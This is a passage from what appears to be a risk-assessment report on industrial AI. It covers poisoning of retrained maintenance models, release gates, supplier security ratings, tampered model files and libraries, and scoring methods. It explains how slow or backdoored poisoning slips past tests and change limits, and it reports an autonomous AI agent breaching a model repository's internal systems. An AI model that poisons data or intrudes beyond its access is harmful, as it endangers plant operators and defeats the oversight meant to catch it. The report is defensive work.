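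The expected share of time is the right figure if the harm builds up gradually or if the attacker can't choose the moment. A poisoned model that wastes fuel costs the plant the same on average under either schedule. If a bearing fails once a year at a random time, there is a 1% chance that a poisoned model is in service at that moment.

Some attacks cause harm only if the poisoned model stays in service long enough. If a bearing gives 30 days' warning before it fails, one poisoned model could hide the warning signs for the whole period when retraining is quarterly. With weekly retraining, the attacker would have to poison at least five versions in a row. If the cycles were independent, the chance of poisoning any particular five would be one in ten billion. No plant should rely on that number, because an attacker who has poisoned one version can probably poison the next.

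### When the formula is wrong

First, the formula fails when one cause affects many cycles. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing a password that lets them edit the historian. Once they have it, they can poison every version. The yearly likelihood is then 1% whether the model is retrained four times a year or 52, and more frequent retraining only makes the poison take effect sooner.

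Retraining cycles are also linked if the plant starts each training run from the previous model. An attacker can use several harmless-looking updates to prepare the model for a later harmful one. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* found that such attacks got past anomaly detection and other defences more easily than ordinary poisoning. The experiments used small images, not sensor data, but they are a good reason not to judge each update in isolation. Training from scratch breaks this link, but it doesn't remove poisoned data from the store.

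Attackers may also be limited by time rather than by the number of retraining cycles. Falsifying a week of readings takes less work than falsifying three months of them, but there are more weeks than quarters in a year. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting access in any three months, the chance in any one week is about 0.08%, and the yearly likelihood is 3.9% whether the plant retrains weekly or quarterly. A disgruntled contractor who visits twice a year has two chances a year to alter records, however often the plant retrains.

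The third problem is that poison can stay in the data store. Many plants train each version on years of accumulated data, so false readings from March may still affect the model in December. If the model is clean in January, each cycle has a 1% chance of adding effective poison, and nobody removes it, the expected share of the year under a poisoned model is 2.5% with four cycles and 22.5% with 52. If the poison affected only one version, the share would be 1% in both cases.

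Whether later clean data weakens the poison depends on the attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about language models, describes an attack that depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. A commenter on the post suggests that clean data counteracts an attack meant to change a model's behaviour broadly, but not a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, because the clean data never contains that phrase. If this also holds for sensor data, retraining on plenty of clean readings would gradually correct a model that underestimates wear in general, but not one that ignores wear only when a rare combination of readings appears.

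### The risk of a stale model

A plant could avoid most of these problems by never retraining, but the model would become less accurate. CISA advises owners to keep refining AI models with new plant data, partly to reduce false alarms. An attacker also has more time to work out how to evade a model that stays the same for years.

An invented example shows how to compare the two risks. Suppose a newly trained model misses 5% of failures, and drift raises that to 25% over a year without retraining. A poisoned model misses every failure, and each retraining cycle has a 1% chance of being poisoned, as before.

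| Cycles per year | Failures missed without poisoning | If each poisoning lasts one cycle | If poison stays in the data store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 52 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 26.5% |

Weekly retraining is the best of the three schedules if each poisoning lasts only one cycle, but the worst if poisoned data stays in the data store, in which case quarterly retraining is best. A plant that reliably removes bad data can therefore retrain much more often than one that doesn't.

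The 1% chance per cycle is probably far too high for most plants. At 0.01%, weekly retraining would be best even if the poison stayed in the store. Drift happens at every plant that changes, but poisoning requires an attacker with a motive and access. Most plants should therefore choose a schedule that keeps the model accurate and focus on making each cycle harder to poison.

Retraining only when accuracy has measurably dropped is a reasonable compromise. It avoids unnecessary retraining, but an attacker may be able to trigger retraining by falsifying readings until the model seems inaccurate. Engineers should look for the cause of the drop before retraining, particularly if the drop affects only one machine.

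### Which release gates help most?

A release gate lowers *p*, the chance that a poisoned model enters service in any one retraining cycle. If the gate stops 80% of poisoned versions, *p* falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of this happening at least once in 52 independent cycles a year falls from 40.7% to 9.9%. With four cycles a year and no gate, the chance is 3.9%. The gate would have to stop about 92% of poisoned versions to bring 52 cycles down to that level. The plant therefore needs a better gate to keep the same yearly risk if it retrains more often.

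| Gate | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trusted test data | A model that has stopped recognising known faults | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test |
| Limits on change | A sudden shift | A series of small shifts, if each is compared only with the last |
| Signed data | Changes made after signing | False readings from the sensor itself |
| Rollback | Harm that somebody notices soon after release | Poisoning older than the oldest saved version |
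| Human approval | Changes with no physical explanation | Subtle changes, especially if reviews are rushed |

**Fixed test data** is probably the most useful gate, because an attacker who controls only new readings can't change it. The plant should store it where neither the training software nor its users can edit it. The test set needs past failures and simulated attacks, including attacks that falsify one sensor at a time. Kravchik and colleagues designed their poison to keep the detector from raising alarms on normal data, so every poisoned version would have passed a test made up only of normal readings.

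A fixed test also goes out of date. If the plant introduces a new product, a good model may fail on old examples, and staff may start to ignore the result. It is better to add new examples after checking them against a physical inspection, and to keep examples of old faults that can still occur.

**Limits on change** need a fixed reference. Suppose a gate lets a model's alarm level for vibration rise by no more than 2% per retraining cycle. Starting at 4 mm/s, the level could reach 4.3 mm/s after four cycles and 11.2 mm/s after 52 without breaking the limit. The gate should therefore compare each new version both with the previous one and with a version that engineers examined carefully, perhaps a year earlier. Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms is a useful addition because it measures the effect on legitimate data.

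Limits will sometimes block a good model. For example, normal vibration may change by much more than 2% after a plant replaces a pump. Engineers should then set a new reference and record the reason, instead of loosening the limit permanently.

**Signed data** lets the plant detect whether readings were changed after a device signed them. This works well against someone who edits the historian, but only if the device signs the data before it reaches a system that person controls. It does nothing against an attacker who heats a temperature sensor or replaces it with one that signs false readings. A signature also can't show whether a maintenance record is true, but it identifies the contractor who wrote it, which may deter lying and will help an investigation.

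**Rollback** limits how long the harm lasts, but it doesn't prevent poisoned versions from entering service. CISA recommends keeping a known good state to restore from and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. Slow poisoning makes it hard to tell which version was good. If a plant retrains weekly, keeps its last ten versions and discovers an attack that began 30 weeks earlier, it has no clean version left. Plants should keep at least one older reference model for each season, along with its training data. They also have to remove the poisoned data, or the next retraining will poison the model again.

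**Human approval** works best when the reviewer knows the machine and can see what changed. For example, an engineer who knows that a pump got new bearings last month may recognise that it doesn't need a higher vibration limit. But more frequent retraining leaves less time for each review. If an engineer has eight working days a year for reviews, each one can take two days with quarterly retraining but only about an hour and a quarter with weekly retraining. Frequent retraining therefore needs automatic checks, with a person reviewing only unusual changes and, every few months, the total change across cycles.

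CISA also recommends testing AI systems on equipment outside production first, then on more realistic equipment as the systems mature. These tests can show whether a new version causes delays or unsafe commands. They won't necessarily expose poisoning, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

The gates work best together, but assessors should check that they fail independently before combining their success rates. Two gates that each stop 80% of poisoned versions would together stop 96% if their failures were unrelated. But if both rely on the same test data and an attacker changes it, both fail at once. A fixed test and a limit on total change are a good minimum, with rollback for whatever gets past them.

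### What to record besides frequency

A threat model that says only "retrained weekly" doesn't give assessors enough information to set a rating. They also need the following.

| What to record | Raise the likelihood of poisoning if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the training data from one source | One gateway, contractor or account supplies most of it | Many independent sources supply it |
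| Who can change data, labels, code and tests | One person or account can change several of them | Different people control them |
| Period the training data covers | It is short and one source dominates, or old data stays in use without checks | It is long and staff check old data against independent records |
| Starting point for training | Each version builds on the last | Training starts from scratch on checked data |
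| Comparison at release | Only the previous version | A fixed reference and past faults |
| Unscheduled retraining | A drop in accuracy starts it automatically | An engineer finds the cause first |
| Saved versions | They cover only a few weeks | They go back further than a slow attack would take |

Assessors should also record how much poisoned data the model can tolerate, if this has been tested. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* gives ways to estimate the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against several common detectors, and treats this estimate as a necessary step in risk analysis. Converting the number to time makes it more useful. For example, if an attacker needs 20 samples and can add one per retraining cycle, staff at a plant that retrains weekly have about five months to notice.

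For the generator model, an entry might read: "The model is retrained quarterly from scratch on three years of data. One gateway supplies all vibration readings. Contractors write the maintenance records, and nobody checks them before training. The release test contains 40 past failures, and only the reliability engineer can edit it." An assessor could infer that monthly retraining would give a dishonest contractor few extra opportunities, while checking a sample of the records against the replaced parts would make the contractor's attack considerably less likely to succeed.

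## Does a supplier's security maturity show how likely a compromise is?

A plant can set its own release gates for a retrained model, but it has less control over a model, library or update that arrives from outside. Most plants cannot inspect a supplier's training servers, so they judge the supplier's maturity, meaning how consistently it follows defined security practices. Maturity is some evidence of how likely intruders are to break into the supplier, but much weaker evidence of whether they would get from there into the plant's model.

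### The suppliers behind one model

The model that predicts generator failures could depend on seven kinds of supplier.

| Supplier | What it contributes | What an attacker who compromised it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | The generator, its sensors and perhaps built-in AI | Device software and built-in models at every site that installs the next update |
| Integrator | Connects and configures the system | The logins, drawings and settings of each plant it serves |
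| Cloud host | Stores readings and runs the training | The data and models of many customers |
| Model developer | Designs and trains the model | Every copy it releases, and any data that customers sent for training |
| Data labeller | Marks which examples show a fault | What the model learns to treat as a fault |
| Open-source library | Code for training or running the model | Any computer that installs the bad version, with that program's permissions |
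| Model repository | Public models that developers adapt | Model files, and the accounts of people who publish them |

A plant may have a contract with only one of these suppliers. The equipment maker might buy the model from a developer, who started from a public model and paid another firm to label the data. Assessors should follow each supply chain until they have listed everyone who can change the model, its data or the code that runs it. This includes firms with no direct connection to the plant, such as the labelling firm. Assessors can leave out suppliers who can't change any of these, such as one that sells office furniture.

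Many of these chains lead back to the same few suppliers. Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, mapped more than 600,000 links between digital suppliers and 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas. In one part of the analysis, about 97% of companies bought from at least one of the 10% of suppliers with the most customers. A compromise of one of those suppliers could affect thousands of companies at once.

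Sharing a supplier doesn't by itself make an attack on any one plant more likely. Suppose 200 plants use the same model developer, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker poisons a release. Each plant's likelihood is 1% a year, the same as if each had its own developer with that chance. With a shared developer, all 200 plants would be affected at once about once a century, instead of about two plants in a typical year. But a supplier with many customers is a more attractive target, so an attempt is more likely.

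### How suppliers demonstrate maturity

Two parts of the ISA/IEC 62443 standards apply directly to suppliers, and both use four maturity levels. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops a product, including threat modelling, secure design, testing, handling reported weaknesses and delivering updates. Part 2-4 covers integrators and maintenance firms, including how they manage accounts, remote access, backups and software updates at a customer's plant.

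| Maturity level | What the supplier can show |
|---|---|
| 1, initial | It does the work, but case by case and often without written procedures |
| 2, managed | It has written procedures and staff trained to follow them |
| 3, defined | It has followed those procedures repeatedly and has the records to prove it |
| 4, improving | It measures the results and uses them to improve |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for a new AI product. A supplier can reach level 2 with a good procedure for handling a compromised model, even if nobody has ever used that procedure.

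Maturity levels are easy to confuse with security levels because both run from 1 to 4, but a security level describes how capable an attacker a given part of a plant must withstand. A supplier at maturity level 4 can sell a simple sensor designed for security level 1.

The IoT Security Maturity Model is broader, covering 18 practices, including patch management and supply-chain risk. It scores each practice on how thoroughly an organisation carries it out and how closely the organisation has adapted it to its industry and system. Cosman, Gilsinn and colleagues (2023), in *IoT Security Maturity Model*, matched these practices to the 62443 requirements for plant owners, product suppliers and integrators, so a plant can use one framework to question all three.

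Most plants also rely on questionnaires and certificates, and some buy outside security ratings. A rating company scans what the supplier exposes to the internet and looks for signs of infection, without entering the supplier's network, then combines the results into a score. SecurityScorecard (2024), which rates more than 12 million organisations, uses a weighted average of over 200 types of measurement and has used machine learning to set the weights.

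| Measure | What it observes | What it can miss about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 62443-4-1 assessment | How the supplier builds, tests and updates products | Where training data came from, and who could change it or its labels |
| 62443-2-4 assessment | How service staff work at customers' plants | Whether those staff can retrain or replace a model |
| IoT Security Maturity Model | How thorough and well adapted the supplier's practices are | Anything about models that the assessors don't think to ask |
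| Questionnaire | What the supplier says about itself | Whatever the supplier doesn't know about its own suppliers |
| General security certificate | Whether an auditor found the required controls within a stated scope | Training servers or labelling firms outside that scope |
| Outside rating | Internet-facing systems and visible infections | Almost everything about how the supplier trains and releases models |

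Each of these measures has some value for AI. Many attacks on a model would begin with a stolen password or an unpatched server, and good general practices make both less likely. But a supplier could score well on all six measures without ever testing its model for a backdoor.

In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) argue that audits and questionnaires are hard to quantify, may not reflect current threats and don't link the weaknesses they find to actual harm. These criticisms are fair, though an auditor can examine a training server that outside scans can't detect. No published study appears to have tested whether suppliers with higher 62443 maturity levels suffer fewer compromises. Almost all the evidence on predicting compromises comes from measurements taken from outside the organisation.

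### Do outside measurements predict breaches?

The best-known positive result is from Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network, such as the share of its web certificates that browsers would not trust and the number of its addresses that sent spam, phishing or scanning traffic. They trained a random forest on these measurements and public incident reports, then tested it on later incidents. It identified 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. For one of the collections of incident reports, it predicted incidents up to a year ahead about as well as one month ahead.

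Even with those error rates, most flagged suppliers would not have a breach, because breaches are rare. Hu and colleagues found that 1.0% to 1.55% of their companies had a known breach in a given year. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suppliers will have a breach this year. A method with Liu and colleagues' error rates would flag nine of the 10, but also 99 of the other 990. Only about one in 12 flagged suppliers would have a breach, as would one of the 892 suppliers that weren't flagged.

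A plant that rejected every flagged supplier would therefore reject 11 safe ones for each dangerous one. The flag would still be very valuable for deciding whom to investigate if its error rates held among similar suppliers, but they probably don't. Liu and colleagues drew their unaffected organisations at random from internet address registries, which include many small networks that nobody would bother to attack or report on. A model can do well on such a sample partly by learning to recognise large organisations.

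In a harder comparison, Hu and colleagues first predicted breaches using only a company's sector and number of employees. Their model gave a company that later had a breach a higher risk score than one that didn't in 76.5% of pairs. Adding security ratings from Bitsight, which sells them, raised this only to 77.8%. Adding information about each company's suppliers, such as their number and whether they had been breached, improved the result by a further 2.3%. This supports tracing the supply chain, although a company with many suppliers may simply have more complicated systems to defend.

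Sector also explained much of the result in a later study, *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025), which estimated an organisation's risk from the software visible on its website. At a 10% false-alarm rate, its model identified 78.0% of the victims in a general collection of incidents but only 60.5% of ransomware victims. A version using only business sector still ranked a victim from the general collection above a non-victim in 90.7% of pairs, largely because so many of the victims were schools and universities. Sector would not help a plant compare two makers of industrial sensors, since both belong to the same one.

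The researchers also collected most of their website data after the incidents, so a victim might have changed its website in response. When they used archived pages from before each incident instead, the results got worse. They attribute this to gaps in the archive, which is plausible because removing the same information from the newer data caused a similar drop. Even so, the 60.5% and 78.0% figures don't measure how well the method forecasts incidents.

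*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) accounts for fixed differences between hospitals, such as size and ownership, which partly avoids the problem of comparing unlike organisations. Each extra point on Bitsight's scale, which runs from 250 to 900, was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, or about 45% lower odds for 100 points. This is better evidence that the ratings contain information about breach risk.

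The hospital study's percentages are unsuitable for a threat model, however, because they are poor estimates of absolute risk. The study put the yearly chance of a breach at 38.3% for a rating of 400, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 74.1%, and for ratings of 450 and above the interval included zero. For low-rated hospitals, the paper's summary gives a range of 14% to 33%, but its results give 38% to 49%. The researchers also selected the sample so that 257 of its 588 hospitals had suffered a breach, a far larger share than among the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from.

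### What the vendors' figures mean

Rating companies advertise larger effects. Bitsight's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* compared 27,458 companies with a database of 2,671 breaches and found that those rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard says companies with its worst grade are 13.8 times as likely to be breached as those with its best, according to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026).

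These ratios compare the two ends of the scale, and few suppliers are at the bottom. The hospitals in Choi and Johnson's sample had an average rating of 630, and the large companies they used for comparison averaged 644. Even a big ratio may not change a threat model's result. If the best-rated suppliers had a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach, the worst would have a 2.5% chance on Bitsight's ratio and 6.9% on SecurityScorecard's. All three figures fall in the ISAGCA scale's "likely" band, which runs from once in 10 years to once in 1,000 years.

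Almost all this research has a commercial connection. Two of the researchers behind the 2015 study worked at QuadMetrics, although US government agencies supported the work. By the 2025 study, one of them worked at another risk-analysis company, SignetRisk Analytics. Edwards and colleagues used data from Bitsight, where Jacobs worked at the time. Bitsight did not fund the hospital study, but Johnson had advised the company and held options in it. Hu and colleagues also relied on Bitsight's ratings and supplier data. These ties don't invalidate the results, but a rating company has little reason to share data for a study that might show its product doesn't work.

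The insurance broker Marsh McLennan could find incidents in its own customers' insurance claims, a source that depends less on publicity. According to Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, Marsh McLennan found that 14 of Bitsight's measures correlated with incidents. The report gives no effect sizes or error rates, and with data on 365,000 organisations even a tiny effect could be statistically significant.

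Knowing how quickly a supplier fixes important weaknesses is more useful to a plant than any overall score. In Marsh McLennan's data, the speed at which organisations fixed such weaknesses had the strongest correlation with incidents. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the most informative single group of measurements described how malicious activity rose and fell over time, including how long an organisation took to clean it up. A plant can ask a supplier when it learned of each of its last ten serious weaknesses and when it released each fix. A long list of published weaknesses with quick fixes is often a better sign than an empty list, which may mean that nobody looked.

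### A mature supplier can sell a weak product

These studies predict a breach somewhere in an organisation. Most incidents in the 2015 data affected websites, and Edwards and colleagues predicted infections with botnet software, not breaches. An intruder who defaces a supplier's home page has not poisoned its models. To do that, the intruder also has to reach the systems that train or release the product, then get the altered version past the supplier and the plant:

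P(plant receives a compromised product) = P(supplier breached) × P(breach reaches training or release) × P(altered product gets through)

Suppose these chances are 5%, 10% and 20% in a given year. Multiplied together, they give 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years. A supplier with much better general security might halve the first figure, and so halve the result. A supplier that keeps its training and release systems separate from its office network might cut the second figure from 10% to 1%, and so cut the result tenfold. These figures are invented, but they show why a plant should spend more time asking about the release system than comparing overall scores.

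The formula leaves out some ways to cause harm. An intruder at the supplier could steal the plant's readings or use the supplier's remote connection to the plant without altering the product, and a dishonest labeller could poison a model without breaching anything. Liu and colleagues excluded deliberate insider misuse from their data and say their method isn't aimed at highly targeted, politically motivated attacks, which would include a state's attempt to reach one power plant through its supplier.

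The supplier's maturity can also differ from the security of the product the plant bought. The product may come from a company the supplier acquired last year, or the plant may run a version that is three years old. The supplier's excellent development team may have built the controller, while a separate group added an AI assistant based on an outside model. Conversely, a small firm with few written procedures may sell a simple model that runs on site, never updates itself and advises one engineer. The firm's low maturity is a reason to test the model carefully, but an attacker would have few chances to exploit a weakness in it.

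Suppliers can also improve a rating without improving the product. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* proposes software that predicts how much each fix would raise an organisation's score. These predictions can help a security team plan its work, but they make it easier to put fixes that raise the score ahead of fixes to the training servers.

### Tampered models and libraries

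Attackers have repeatedly tampered with the shared models and libraries that AI developers rely on. In most known cases, they used the AI component to deliver ordinary malware and did not alter the model's answers.

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models containing such malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The site's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe. The models looked more like a test of the method than a working campaign. In May 2025, the same firm found malicious packages disguised as a toolkit for Alibaba's AI services, with the malicious code hidden in model files.

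Attackers have also tampered with genuine libraries. In December 2024, they compromised the automated system that built releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and added cryptocurrency-mining software to them. Reading only the public source code would not have revealed it. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. These releases stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them.

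Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials in an intrusion in July 2026. At the time of the disclosure, the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models and was still checking whether customer data was affected.

These cases justify a higher rating for any plant or supplier that automatically installs the newest version of public AI software. Waiting a week or two before installing a routine release would avoid many malicious versions, because repositories often remove them within hours or days. Urgent security fixes need to be installed sooner. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often people alter shared models to give wrong answers, as researchers did in the Yuri Gagarin demonstration. But such tampering is less likely to be discovered,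 because malware scanners can't detect it.

### Evidence about the product itself

A plant can ask for five things that bear directly on the product, and it can test most of the answers.

| Evidence | What it improves | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| A component list that covers AI | How fast the plant learns that a bad component affects it | Name one library or base model and time the supplier's answer |
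| Signed models | The chance of stopping a file altered after signing | Alter a copy of the model on a test system and see whether the product rejects it |
| A duty to disclose intrusions | How long a compromised model stays in use | Compare the dates of past incidents with the dates of the notices |
| On-site operation | How many outsiders can reach the readings and the model | Disconnect the internet link on a test system |
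| The right to switch AI features off | How quickly the plant can end the harm | Switch them off during planned maintenance |

**Component lists.** A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. For AI, it should also name the base model, the datasets, the firms that labelled them and the service that hosts the model. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. When a library is reported compromised, a plant can use the list to check whether it is affected, which may take weeks without one. The list doesn't prevent an attack, and it can't show that a named dataset is clean.

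**Signed models.** The supplier calculates a digital fingerprint of every file and signs the set, so that any later change is detectable. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, released a common method for signing models in April 2025. The signature should cover the settings and the code that prepares the data as well as the model's parameters, because an attacker could change the output by altering any of them. The supplier should keep the signing key away from the training system, so that an intruder there can't use it to sign a poisoned model.

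Disclosure helps most if the contract specifies what the supplier must report. Otherwise, the supplier may believe it has no duty to report an intrusion into a labelling firm. The contract should name training data, labels, model files and release systems, and set a reporting deadline in hours or days.

Running the model on site can remove the cloud host from the supplier map. The developer, labeller, library and repository stay on it because the model already contains what they supplied.

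A right to switch AI features off is useful only if the machine works properly without them. The plant should also check the setting after every update, in case the update switches the features back on.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) legally requires some of this evidence. It applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers, gateways and AI software. A cloud service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. A forecasting service that a plant uses only through a website may fall outside the Act.

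Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report any weakness in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market. The Act's examples of a severe incident include an attacker getting malicious code into the channel that delivers a manufacturer's updates.

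The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings, provide security updates and keep a component list that covers at least the direct dependencies. They will normally have to support a product for at least five years, but a plant may run the equipment for twenty. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from these later duties unless somebody substantially modifies them.

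In December 2026, a plant can expect prompt reports but can't assume that the law already requires its supplier to keep a component list. Even after 2027, the manufacturer won't have to give customers that list, so the plant should ask for it in the contract. Manufacturers of most products will be allowed to assess their own compliance, so the mark on the product is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

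The Act is less clear about attacks on models. According to its preamble, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. But a manufacturer can report only the attacks it recognises, so a supplier that has reported nothing since September 2026 deserves only slightly more trust than one that reported nothing before then.

### When to raise or lower the supplier rating

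Assessors should give each supplier a separate likelihood rating for each thing it can change, not one for the whole company. An integrator might deserve a low rating for poisoning, because it never handles training data, and a high one for direct interference with the process, because it can log in to the controllers.

A confirmed intrusion into a supplier's training or release system is the best reason to raise the likelihood rating. The rating should stay raised until the supplier has rebuilt the system and shown that its released models are clean. Slow fixes, an unknown base model and a refusal to discuss the firms that label its data also justify a higher rating. A very poor outside security score is a reason to question the supplier quickly, but a 50-point difference between two ordinary suppliers should not change the rating.

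A certificate justifies a lower rating only if its scope includes the team and systems that produce the AI component and the supplier has reached at least level 3. Successful checks on the product are better evidence. If a test system rejects an altered model, assessors can lower the rating for tampering during delivery. If the supplier can trace a named library within a day, they can expect a bad library to cause harm for a shorter time. These checks reveal little about whether someone poisoned the data before training. To assess that, they need tests of the model's behaviour or records of where the data came from.

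## How should the factors be combined?

Once assessors have rated the five factors and judged who might want to attack, they must combine these judgements into a likelihood for each attack. The choice of method matters because assessors can rate an attack as "high" using one method and almost impossible using another. They can average the factors, add up what the attack requires, trace its routes on a diagram, or estimate how many attacks to expect in a year.

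### Averaging the factors

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a method that scores eight factors from 0 to 9. Four concern the attackers: their skill, their motive, the access they would need and the size of the group. The others concern the weakness: how easy it is to find and to exploit, how widely people know about it, and whether anyone would notice an attack. The likelihood is the average:

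L = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 8

An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

Averaging lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another, but an attack needs every step to work. Suppose assessors score this report's five factors from 0 to 9, with 9 the most worrying, and average them. Every factor gets 9 except exposure, which gets 0 because the attacker has no route to the model, its data or its updates. The average is 36/5 = 7.2, which is "high" on OWASP's bands, even though the attack can't begin.

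OWASP lets users weight the factors, but this doesn't solve the problem. For the attack to come out as "low", exposure would need more than two thirds of the total weight. A system that scored 9 for exposure and 0 for everything else would then come out as "high", even if nobody was capable of attacking it.

The skill factor is also hard to score when attackers use AI. OWASP's score rises with the attackers' own skill, so a novice with a capable AI agent would score 1 unless assessors also counted the agent's skill. OWASP acknowledges years of debate about this factor and refers readers to more established methods, including NIST's guide.

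OWASP's informal version is better because assessors look for the factors that control the result, so they would see the zero for exposure and stop. Averaging is acceptable for quickly sorting a long list of attacks if the plant first removes any that lack a necessary condition.

### Adding up what the attack demands

Attack potential measures how much an attack demands, so a higher score means a less likely attack. ETSI (2025) takes the scoring from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, and adds up five factors:

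attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment

The table applies ETSI's points to two attacks on the generator model. The choice of points for each attack is illustrative.

| Factor | ETSI's range | Contractor falsifies records | Outsider alters live readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 0 | 8 |
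| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 3 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult), or 999 (none) | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke) | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 8 | 36 |

ETSI grades the contractor's 8 points as "basic" and the outsider's 36 as "beyond high", the top grade, for scores of 25 or more. Assessors then compare the grade with a threat level, which combines the attacker's motivation and capability. A highly motivated contractor with almost no technical capability has a low threat level, but the attack is rated "likely" because it requires so little. A highly motivated group with significant resources has a severe threat level, yet its attack is rated "unlikely".

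An attack with no sufficient window of opportunity gets 999 points, which no other factor can offset. The next step partly undoes this by giving every total above 24 the same grade, "beyond high". For the most capable and determined attackers, ETSI rates any attack with this grade as "possible", and the risk as "critical" if the impact is high. ETSI reasons that a state with a cyber division can succeed even at this grade. That is sensible for an attack that scores 30, but not for one that nobody has time to carry out. Assessors should record such an attack as blocked, along with the evidence, and leave it out of the calculation.

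Frequent retraining could close the window in this way. ETSI's example is a key that changes every week when the attack needs two weeks. However, inputs that mislead one version of a model may well mislead the next, so weekly retraining may not stop an attacker who needs a month of queries. A plant would need test results to justify a score of 999.

AI assistance can change several scores at once. If it cuts the outsider's work to a month and lets one proficient person replace several experts, the total falls from 36 to 25, which is still "beyond high". But 7 of those points are for equipment, because ETSI tells assessors to count specialist AI software as bespoke, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. That rating fits an attacker who has to train a substitute model on stolen recordings. An attacker who only rents a general-purpose agent arguably needs just standard equipment, which would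 reduce the total to 18, or "moderate". At a severe threat level, the lower equipment rating would change the attack's likelihood from "unlikely" to "likely".

ETSI (2022) had already extended an earlier version of the method to systems that contain AI. It warns that embedded AI can worsen each of the five factors but adds no new factors or points, so assessors have to decide how much worse each one gets.

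The points for time can also mislead, because they make an attack that takes years to develop look unlikely even if the equipment will stay in use for decades. ETSI therefore adds a check from its work on quantum computers:

X + Y + T > Z

X is how long the equipment must stay secure, Y is how long it would take to replace its protection, T is how long people would need to trust the replacement, and Z is how long it would take to break the existing protection. If the inequality holds, ETSI classes the risk as critical, regardless of the points. For a controller that must stay secure for 15 years, with three more years needed to replace its protection and trust the replacement, any attack that becomes practical within 18 years makes the risk critical. Because AI is improving quickly, the check would probably class the risk to almost every old controller as critical, so it is more useful for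 deciding what to buy than for ranking threats.

### Tracing the routes

An attack tree starts with the harm, such as a hidden generator failure, and works back to its possible causes. If an attacker needs every condition on a branch, assessors multiply the probabilities. If any one condition is enough, they use the formula for combining attack paths. A branch has a probability of zero if any necessary condition does, which avoids the problem with averaging. An attack graph is similar, except that one condition, such as a stolen password, can lead to several branches.

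*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs from a network's configuration and known weaknesses. The original program can show that an attacker can edit a file, but not that the file contains training data or that editing it could change the decisions of a model on another server. The extension adds models, their data and their retraining to the graph.

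The researchers demonstrated it on an invented company network where an attacker could mislead the model in two ways. For evasion, the attacker only had to send queries to a prediction service on the internet. For poisoning, they had to take over a web server, exploit a flaw in the training data store, alter the data and wait for the hourly retraining.

| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
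| Evasion | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

Poisoning had twice the impact but also required two ordinary break-ins, so under this method evasion should be dealt with first. That is reasonable for this network, but the ranking depends on how an inconsistency in the paper is resolved. The formula assigns a probability of 0.35 to attacks on models that perform well, whereas the example assigns it to an attack on a model that performs poorly. The example is probably right, but if the formula is used as printed, both routes have a risk of 0.2.

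Bitton and colleagues took these probabilities from CVSS scores for attack complexity, where even the most complex attack gets 0.35. They did not estimate whether anyone would try an attack, so none of the numbers is a yearly likelihood. The graph also represents continuous retraining as a condition that is either met or not, so weekly and hourly retraining would get the same result.

Eight experts scored the severity of the attacks, and they agreed fairly well. They considered the model file the hardest thing for an attacker to reach and sensor data one of the easiest. At a plant with a fenced turbine hall and a supplier who emails model files, the model file could be easier to reach than the sensor data. A plant can use the graph's structure, but it should use its own estimates.

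### Counting attacks per year

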